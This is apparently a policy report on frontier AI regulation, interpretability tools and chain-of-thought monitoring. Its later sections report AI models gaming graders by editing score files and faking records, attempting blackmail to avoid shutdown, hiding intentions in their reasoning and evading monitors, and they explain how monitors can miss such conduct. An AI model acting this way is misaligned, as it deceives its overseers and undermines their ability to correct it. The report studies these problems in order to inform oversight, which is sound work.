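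If the model had broken into another company's servers, neither state law would require the developer to tell that company, although other laws might. The public might learn very little, because each state's annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed will be anonymous. California will publish its first summary in January 2027, and New York will follow a year later.

### What has disclosure produced so far?

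It is hard to say how many of the published frameworks exist because of the law. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, though not consistently. The law now requires companies to publish a framework and follow it.

The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it had complied, and that a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in its framework. State officials would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty had become public by early December. The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow their own rules, because vague rules are harder to break.

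The attack on Hugging Face in July was a more serious test of the reporting rules. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. However, the agents' faked records were meant for an automated scorer, and the company would have had to accept that they showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research group, thought it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered a duty to report in California, New York or Illinois, which has a similar law.

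The public learned about the attack anyway, because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. This is some evidence that companies will reveal embarrassing incidents without a legal duty, but OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had already published its own account. A company may be less willing to disclose an incident that stayed inside it.

No independent body appears to have graded the companies' SB 53 filings individually. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly assessment of nine AI companies, which covers safety practices more broadly. According to KQED, the institute recently warned that many frontier developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments. If that is right, mandatory disclosure has not stopped the retreat, though it should make it easier to see.

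*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the design of SB 53 a year after it passed. It calls the law a critical first step, but recommends that California get enough information on serious incidents, strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Several contributors have close ties to organisations the law affects. One writer has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser now works at OpenAI.

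In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents, independent verification of AI companies' frameworks and the placement of outside evaluators within the companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. On November 18, Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state had published its recommendations, which include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. The recommendations still need legislation to take effect.

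### Can companies game the rules?

A company could satisfy SB 53 on paper by writing a cautious-sounding framework that commits it to very little. Zvi Mowshowitz, of the newsletter thezvi, says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He also accuses Anthropic of already doing something like this. Anthropic has long had its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. He thinks this shows that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

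The existence of two documents is weaker evidence than Mowshowitz suggests. Anthropic has to publish the compliance framework, so anyone can compare it with the older policy, and he does not name a promise in one that contradicts the other. A company also has an innocent reason to keep the two separate. If it can be fined for breaking any promise in its only safety document, its lawyers will want to remove the ambitious promises.

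Still, the separation has legal consequences, because California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. That rule probably wouldn't apply if Anthropic dropped a promise that appeared only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. This ban would cover a company that claimed to be following a policy it had secretly abandoned, but not one that abandoned the policy openly.

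The more general criticism is harder to answer, because the state can punish a company for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. SB 53 itself gives government bodies few ways to check what companies claim, although Singer and colleagues say the "trust but verify" approach empowers them to do so. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a model or demand the raw results of a company's tests. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own protocols, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that in 2026 the state passed two further laws, which create a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors.

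Disclosure can still be useful without those powers. Mowshowitz himself says that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain information that is embarrassing for the companies or alarming for everyone else. Employees can expose a false report, and outsiders can compare one company's tests with another's. Disclosure works best when companies are trying to be honest. A company that wanted to hide something would mainly have to worry about being exposed by its own staff, so the narrow definition of a covered employee is one of the law's more serious faults.

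Amodei now thinks disclosure is not enough and wants compulsory outside testing, with government power to block dangerous models. He presents this as the second stage of Anthropic's plan from 2025, when the company supported disclosure as a way to gather evidence. The incidents of 2026 did provide evidence, but much of it came from voluntary disclosures and outside investigators, so it does little to show that the reporting system works.

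### Will federal law override the states?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. By December 2026, the Trump administration had been trying for a year to get rid of state AI laws without a federal statute that preempted them.

Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act. Its blueprint said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could keep enforcing general laws on fraud and child protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed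 a policy statement claiming that federal rules already preempt some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC disputes the administration's power to do any of this without Congress.

The main proposal in Congress is a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every six months, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These duties would expire at the same time as the limit on states, unless Congress renewed them.

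Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the administration's plans. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. California wants to strengthen SB 53 in those areas, so the bill could block much of what Newsom's agencies recommended in November. Trahan has been rewriting the bill, and in a November 19 summary she proposed "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

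*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 1 debate on whether federal law should override state AI rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued that differing state rules would confuse national companies and hurt small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed a long freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI," but accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

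Schruers's case is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for frontier safety. California and New York share most of their definitions, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can report within 72 hours in both states. The three-year freeze is harder to defend, because the gaps in SB 53 became obvious within eight months of the law taking effect. A floor would let states fix such gaps, but somebody would have to decide whether a state law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as more protective.

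Safety advocates had argued over a similar bargain in 2025. Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged them to accept broad preemption in exchange for federal frontier rules, because they expected the advocates' position to weaken. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Shakeel Hashim replied that the advocates were in a strong position and should concede only narrow preemption. His view looks stronger after the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But a federal floor would still need some Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. If President Trump vetoed it, it would need many more, because an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

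## How would looking inside a model be used, and how reliable is it?

A disclosure law can only make AI companies reveal what they know, and they know little about why their models behave as they do. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the numbers inside a model. Their work could matter a great deal for policy, because a model that was deceiving its developer might pass every test and still show signs of the deception in its internal activity.

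In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued for looking inside models. He wrote that developers grow models more than they build them, because they choose the data and the training method but nobody designs the mechanisms that result. He wanted developers to have the equivalent of a very accurate MRI scan. They would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that let users get round its safeguards. They would then train the model further to fix any problems and scan it again to check whether the training had worked.

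Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei expected an "MRI for AI" that works even on very advanced models within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the tool might come too late.

His policy requests were mild by comparison. He opposed a law making companies scan their models, because it wasn't clear what they should have to do. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He also wanted export controls on chips, which he thought could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China. They could use part of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

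These requests suited Anthropic. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and it has a reason not to want a scanning law that it would have to obey. Still, his technical objection to a mandate was sound in 2025, and later evidence has only partly weakened it.

### How the methods work

A model passes each token of a text through dozens of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for that token, often thousands, called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every text. To read a concept from inside the model, a researcher looks for a pattern in the activations that correlates with it.

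The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to detect harmful requests. She collects thousands of prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them all through the model and records the activations at one layer. A program then looks for a set of multipliers that gives harmful prompts a high total and harmless ones a low total:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

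The a's are the model's activations, the w's are the probe's multipliers and b is a constant. A score above some cut-off raises an alarm. Running the probe takes very little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on Gemma 2, a small model with published weights. They trained the probe on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included new tricks for disguising harmful requests, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.999, which means it would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. This is an excellent result, but AUROC doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which depends on the cut-off score for flagging a prompt.

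Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's language model interpretability team and worked on the study, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that probes are a "really boring technique that actually work". Their main limit is that they need labelled examples. Harmful requests are easy to write, but nobody has a large set of recordings of a frontier model secretly working against its developer, so a probe for deception has to learn from staged examples. Real deception may look different inside the model.

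Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody had labelled. The difficulty is that a model stores more concepts than it has numbers to hold them, so each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that describes the activations as a short list of "features" chosen from a very long menu, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Its training minimises

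(error in the rebuilt activations) + λ × (number of active features),

where λ sets how strongly the training favours short lists. In one experiment the DeepMind team used a menu of 131,000 features for a single layer. A person or another AI model then looks at the passages in which a feature is most active and gives it a name.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, using this method. According to Amodei, they include one for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. He thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3%.

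In the DeepMind team's tests, a detector built from about 20 features worked well on familiar prompts but did clearly worse than the plain probe on new ones. The team had hoped features would do better on new prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should ignore accidental patterns. A single feature could not fit even the training examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

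The features did help the team check the data. They showed that some of the harmless prompts were questions while all the harmful ones were instructions, so a detector could have done well just by spotting question marks. The team still lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, also found that they had no consistent advantage over simpler methods, even for spotting flaws in data.

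Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not beat a probe at sorting prompts, so he thought the DeepMind experiment said little about whether the features were complete. His objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which tested autoencoders on an artificial case where the true features were known in advance. The autoencoders recovered 9% of them. They may do better on real models, but a regulator shouldn't accept a list of features as an inventory of a model's knowledge or goals. The list is more useful to an investigator who needs ideas about where to look.

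Probes and features show which patterns accompany a concept, and steering tests whether a pattern affects what the model does. The researcher changes the activations while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + s × (direction of the concept).

A positive s strengthens the concept and a negative s weakens it. Researchers can also remove the pattern, which they call ablation. When Anthropic strengthened a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

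The most important new method of 2026 came from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic. Their "Jacobian lens" turns activations into words. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations would alter the model's output, both immediately and later in the text. They average these effects over 1,000 texts, to separate what a pattern generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to do in one context. This gives a table of effects, J, which they apply to any new activations a:

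word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × a)).

U is the model's own table for turning its last layer into words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words roughly describe what the model is processing at that moment.

*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it shows up in the lens partway through. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so it was evidently using the pattern to work out its answer.

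Nanda replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and describes this work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic commissioned. He works for a competitor, so his agreement is stronger evidence than another paper from Anthropic would be. But he couldn't repeat the tests on Claude itself without access to its weights.

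### Finding a hidden aim before release

The most obvious use for these tools is to check a finished model for aims its developer never intended. In March 2025, Anthropic reported a trial of this, in which one group deliberately trained a flaw into a model and four teams had to find it.

The flaw concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The test model had learned that reward models have certain fixed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. It tailored its answers to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. For example, it tended to add chocolate when asked for a banana bread recipe. The exercise compared black-box access, in which investigators can only prompt the model and read its answers, with white-box access, which lets them look inside it. Amodei wrote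 that multiple teams found the flaw and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

This result was encouraging, but it later came to look like weaker evidence for interpretability. Marks, who worked on the exercise, said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, had turned out to be a good alternative to sparse autoencoders. Investigators could use it to search the training data without looking inside the model. The exercise shows that people with enough access can find a planted aim, but not that they need interpretability to do it.

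In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on the same model. Just before the model began its answer, the words "reward" and "bias" often appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared in a normal version of the model. An older, simpler lens did not show either word.

However, the researchers knew which words to count. An investigator who didn't know the answer might easily have passed over "reward" and "bias" in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

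The paper's other test model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. When this model was asked for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, the lens ranked "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top of its list before the model had written any code. For the normal model, the list had "code", "request" and "prompt" instead. The difference was large across 40 coding prompts. The lens showed no sign of trouble on prompts unrelated to coding, so a tester who only chatted with the misaligned model would have missed the problem.

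The warning words were also common at an earlier stage, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet practised it. The lens may therefore have detected what the model had recently read as well as what it was inclined to do. That may not matter much for a first screening, since either would be worth investigating, but it would matter if a regulator wanted to treat the lens's output as proof of intent.

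### Checking whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test

Models often detect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason may not behave well elsewhere. Evaluators can't tell whether this is happening by watching the model's behaviour in the same test. But they can partly suppress the model's recognition of the test by steering, which means altering its internal activations, and see whether its behaviour changes.

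Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their scenario, the model is an email assistant that discovers an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on, before the model had written anything. "Leverage" appeared as the model read about the affair.

The researchers then switched off the patterns for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%, up from 0 of 180.

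The model still refrained from blackmail in 167 runs, usually giving moral reasons, so most of its good behaviour did not depend on spotting the test. Nanda warns in his commentary that errors in the lens probably matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them, because ablation removes only part of a concept and may disturb others. Some of the 13 blackmail attempts could therefore be a side effect of the ablation. The result is still worrying, because the model had scored perfectly on the ordinary test.

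This is probably the most useful thing interpretability can currently offer a regulator. It doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model, and it gives a number that can be compared with the ordinary test result. It may not need elaborate tools either. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to earlier work by Anthropic on test recognition in Claude Sonnet, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

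### Watching a model at work

The same tools could run while people use a model. Smith and colleagues thought probes were already good enough for low-compute monitoring of unsafe behaviour in frontier models. A probe can flag a conversation for closer inspection even when the user has disguised the request.

The Jacobian lens might help detect a model's own misconduct. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to transcripts from the audit that Anthropic carried out before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one case, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures. In another case, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model made that switch, and "fake" before it had written anything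 that suggested deception.

A careful reviewer could have caught the edited score file without looking inside the model, because the edit was in the record. The lens added evidence that the model had not made an innocent mistake. That evidence helps a company decide how to respond, and it might have helped after the Hugging Face attack, when investigators had to infer motives from what the agents wrote.

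The lens can be just as useful for clearing a model of suspicion. An earlier case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. An auditor gave the model invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability, which looked like a cover-up. The model did mislead the user, but the lens showed the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it had correctly taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

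Anthropic chose all of these cases, and in each one it already knew that something odd had happened. They don't show how often the same words would appear during harmless work, such as helping a novelist with a story about fraud. Anthropic estimates that the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The lens can also only find concepts that match a single token. With those patterns removed, Claude could still write fluently and answer simple questions, but it could hardly reason in several steps. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model might misbehave without using these patterns if it had practised enough. Such a monitor would work best against plans the model has to think through, which are also the ones most likely to appear in its written reasoning.

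### Can a scan justify allowing or blocking a model?

A regulator would like to block models that fail a scan and allow those that pass, but Nanda thinks interpretability is not reliable enough for this. He once believed it was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because he thought a deceptive model could give its overseers the answers they wanted much more easily than it could fake its internal activity.

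Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, now considers it a double standard to fault behavioural tests for being unreliable when every current method of looking inside a model is unreliable too. The tools make errors, and a search that finds no deception may have missed it. Someone who understood 99% of a model would still not know what the other 1% was doing. Nanda's strongest claim is about using today's research methods on superintelligent systems, and he is more hopeful about the models that will come before superintelligence.

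For those models, Nanda recommends several imperfect layers of defence, including interpretability. Other layers could include reading a model's written reasoning, setting traps that tempt it to misbehave, and questioning many copies separately to look for contradictions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Nanda and Amodei both want to combine scans with other methods, but they disagree about how reliable a scan can become. So far the evidence fits Nanda's view better, even though the Jacobian lens is real progress. Nanda expects the lens to be moderately useful and would like to use it on Google's Gemini models. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and says that basically no existing interpretability method does better.

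Even a very good detector would run into trouble if dangerous models were rare. Suppose that a regulator scans 1,000 new versions of models and that 10 of them have a dangerous hidden aim. The scan catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, and generous. The scan would flag

0.90 × 10 = 9 dangerous models, and

0.05 × 990 = 49.5 safe ones.

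Only 9 of the 58 or so flagged models, about 15%, would be dangerous. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would stop five or six safe models for each dangerous one. A cleared model would have about a 1 in 940 chance of being dangerous, down from 1 in 100 before the scan. But the scan would still miss one dangerous model, which may be enough for a catastrophe.

Raising the cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous models. If the scan flagged 0.5% of safe models and caught 60% of dangerous ones, it would flag about five safe models and miss four dangerous ones.

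A different kind of check on the flagged models would work better. If it had the original scan's error rates, it would confirm about eight of the nine dangerous models and clear all but two or three of the safe ones, so roughly three-quarters of the models that failed both checks would be dangerous. This is the arithmetic behind Nanda's layers, and it works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A harmless model trained on a lot of crime fiction, for example, might fail both checks.

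The regulator's bigger problem is that nobody knows the real error rates. Researchers can measure how often a method catches flaws they have planted themselves, but a flaw that arises by accident may look different. They also don't know how many models have dangerous aims. For now, a scan that finds a problem is a good reason to investigate a model before releasing it, but a clean scan is weak evidence that the model is safe. A regulator should not let a clean scan outweigh a worrying result from another test.

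### What could a law require now?

The evidence doesn't support making a clean scan a condition of release. Disclosure, which Amodei proposed in 2025, is the easiest thing to require. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify which methods to use. An amendment could require them to report whether they looked inside the model, which version they examined, what they were looking for and what they found. It should also cover failed attempts and error rates on planted flaws, because otherwise companies could publish only their most striking examples.

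Giving outside testers more than prompt access would achieve more. Probes, steering and the Jacobian lens all require the model's weights, or a way to run calculations on them. Testers could work on the company's own machines under its security rules, so the company wouldn't have to hand over a copy. The resources needed for the lens are not much of an obstacle, since Nanda found that it seemed to work well with only ten short prompts and thinks it would be feasible on frontier models.

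The experiments also suggest that testers should ask for the training data and earlier versions of the model, as well as the weights. In the 2025 exercise, searching the training data was a strong alternative to looking inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues recognised the cheating model partly by comparing it with a clean version, which is possible only if the company provides earlier versions. A law that promised "access to the model" without mentioning these things might give testers little more than an ordinary customer gets. The European Commission's power to evaluate models itself gives Europe a starting point, and California's agencies have been considering evaluators who would work inside the companies.

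Another advantage of outside testers is that they can keep their methods from the developer. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam, because the readings stop being an independent check if a company trains a model to produce good ones. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its conduct. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens, and the model behaved less dishonestly. Removing those patterns undid most of the improvement, so in this case they reflected a real change. But the experiment also shows that a developer can alter what the lens displays, so a tester who relied on the word "honest" would have to trust that the developer had changed the behaviour as well.

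Governments could also pay for research. A lot of interpretability work needs no frontier-scale computing, and Anthropic has published code for the lens that works on open-weight models. Blind trials would be the most useful research to fund. One group would plant different flaws in some models and leave others unaltered. Independent teams would then try to tell them apart, some by looking inside the models and others by using ordinary tests and the training data. This would repeat the 2025 exercise on a much larger scale, with enough unaltered models to measure how often each method raises a false alarm. The trials would still cover only planted flaws, but regulators could use the measured error rates instead of guessing.

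## Can a model's written reasoning be used to oversee it?

Using interpretability tools requires training and access to a model's weights. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, is ordinary text that a person or another model can read. Older chatbots could also write out their reasoning if a user asked. But developers had trained them to produce text that people liked, and this training pushed their reasoning to look helpful and harmless, like everything else they wrote.

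During reinforcement learning, reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in 2024, write a long chain of thought and then an answer, and the grader scores only the answer. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* that this gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. He writes that OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly to avoid later pressure to clean it up, and partly to stop competitors from copying it.

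Models' written reasoning has often been surprisingly frank. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on coding tasks, and another model that could flag the cheating by reading their reasoning. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators relied mainly on the agents' reasoning to work out what the agents had been trying to do.

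Still, a model's written reasoning is not a record of its computation. The model's internal activity can determine its answer before it writes any reasoning, and the text may then be a justification for that answer. Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way of interpreting the model.

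### Why hard tasks may force a model to reason in the open

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, makes the best-known case for reading the reasoning anyway. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body. Their argument rests on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models.

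While a Transformer works on a token, information moves only upwards through its layers. If the model needs to do more work on a result that has reached the top, it has to write the result down as text and read it back in. For example, a hypothetical model that can do ten steps of reasoning per token couldn't work through a 200-step plan entirely internally if each step depended on the one before. It would have to write down intermediate results about twenty times.

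Models also write down reasoning that they could have done without writing. A monitor can use this reasoning too, but later training could remove it because the model doesn't need to write it down. A model that has to write down its reasoning to do a task can't stop without losing the ability to do that task.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge some gaps in the argument. The reasoning has to appear somewhere in the text, but nothing guarantees that a person can understand it, although models usually use words in their normal sense because they learned from human writing. Even on a hard task, the incriminating part of the reasoning might be short enough to leave out. Some harmful acts also need little thought. For example, an agent that already controls a company's servers could delete a database with one command.

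Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could make the reasoning less useful:

- Reinforcement learning on a larger scale could let the text drift away from readable English, because only the result earns a reward.
- Developers could train the reasoning directly, for example to be shorter or less offensive, and the model might learn what to leave out.
- Training the answers to please people could change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.
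- New architectures could let models do long stretches of reasoning without writing anything.

They ask developers to agree on standard tests of monitorability, publish the results for each model and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy it. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier version. But they would accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in the model's behaviour. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve the kind of written reasoning models produce today could rule out better safety methods.

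### Do models admit what influenced them?

In an experiment published in April 2025, Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often made up false arguments for those answers and did not mention the hints.

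These results show that an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the model. They show much less about long tasks, because the hints in tests of this kind were very easy to use. One hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, which a model can use without needing to write anything about it.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the reasoning would still contain enough information to monitor a model in practice. METR gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues that ranged from trivial to difficult. Some of the clues were puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with these puzzles, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

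The models still often failed to admit that they had used a clue. In an example METR invented, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. It lies about its source, but a reader can see that the calculation has nothing to do with the original problem. An automated detector that had not seen the clues caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest runs. It did almost as well on the easy clues, presumably because a correct answer with no proper working looks suspicious.

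METR's results are good evidence that monitoring can still be useful despite Anthropic's low percentages. But METR used an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and a mathematics puzzle is very different from sabotage inside an AI company. The models also date from 2025. As models become able to do more without written reasoning, fewer tasks will require it.

Reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In a simulated security exercise that AISI ran in 2026, one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. It missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, Exame reports. OpenAI's system card does not explain the difference or give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A plausible excuse in the reasoning may have persuaded the monitor. A company should therefore check the actions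 separately and not dismiss a suspicious action because the reasoning seems to justify it.

### How monitorable is GPT-6 Astra?

The decline that Korbak and colleagues feared had begun by September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it escaped detection by OpenAI's monitors.

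OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks.

The lower number of flags is hard to interpret, because a monitor raises fewer flags if the model behaves better or if the monitor catches less. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's violations and 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags for the same conduct. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so better behaviour is probably at least part of the explanation. But a fall in monitorability makes evidence of good behaviour less convincing, even when the behaviour has improved.

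The change was also fast. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model could almost never control its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. OpenAI presented this as good news for safety, and The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covered it the same way. The accompanying study also found that more reinforcement learning reduced this kind of control. Six months later, Astra could control its reasoning much more often.

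Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less than before on models' written reasoning to oversee them. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other models, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything. He hopes to reverse some of this decline, partly by combining written reasoning with readings of the model's internal activity.

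For now, companies still get some value from monitoring a model's written reasoning. During a training run in September, a model reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system reads internal activity and tool use as well as reasoning, so the reasoning may not have been what led to the alert.

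### What could regulators ask for?

The mildest useful rule would keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning during training. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for thinking about cheating did not stop most of the cheating and taught the model to hide its intentions. It advised developers against strongly training the reasoning like this. A company that wants to show users a presentable version of the reasoning can have a separate model summarise it.

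Such a rule would be a small burden but difficult to enforce. An outsider can't tell from a finished model whether a grader saw its reasoning during training, so an auditor would have to inspect the training code and records. Regulators would also have to decide whether a message from one agent to another counts as reasoning. A ban could include an exception for research, because training the reasoning might make models safer.

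A second rule would require companies to report monitorability for each model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and says the company measures it during training and before deployment. SB 53 does not specifically require companies to report it. Regular reports would show whether the decline in Astra's monitorability is typical of the industry, but they wouldn't stop companies from releasing models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline on the day it released the model.

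The strongest option would make monitorability a condition for building more capable models. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, set partly by how well a model predicts text. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability.

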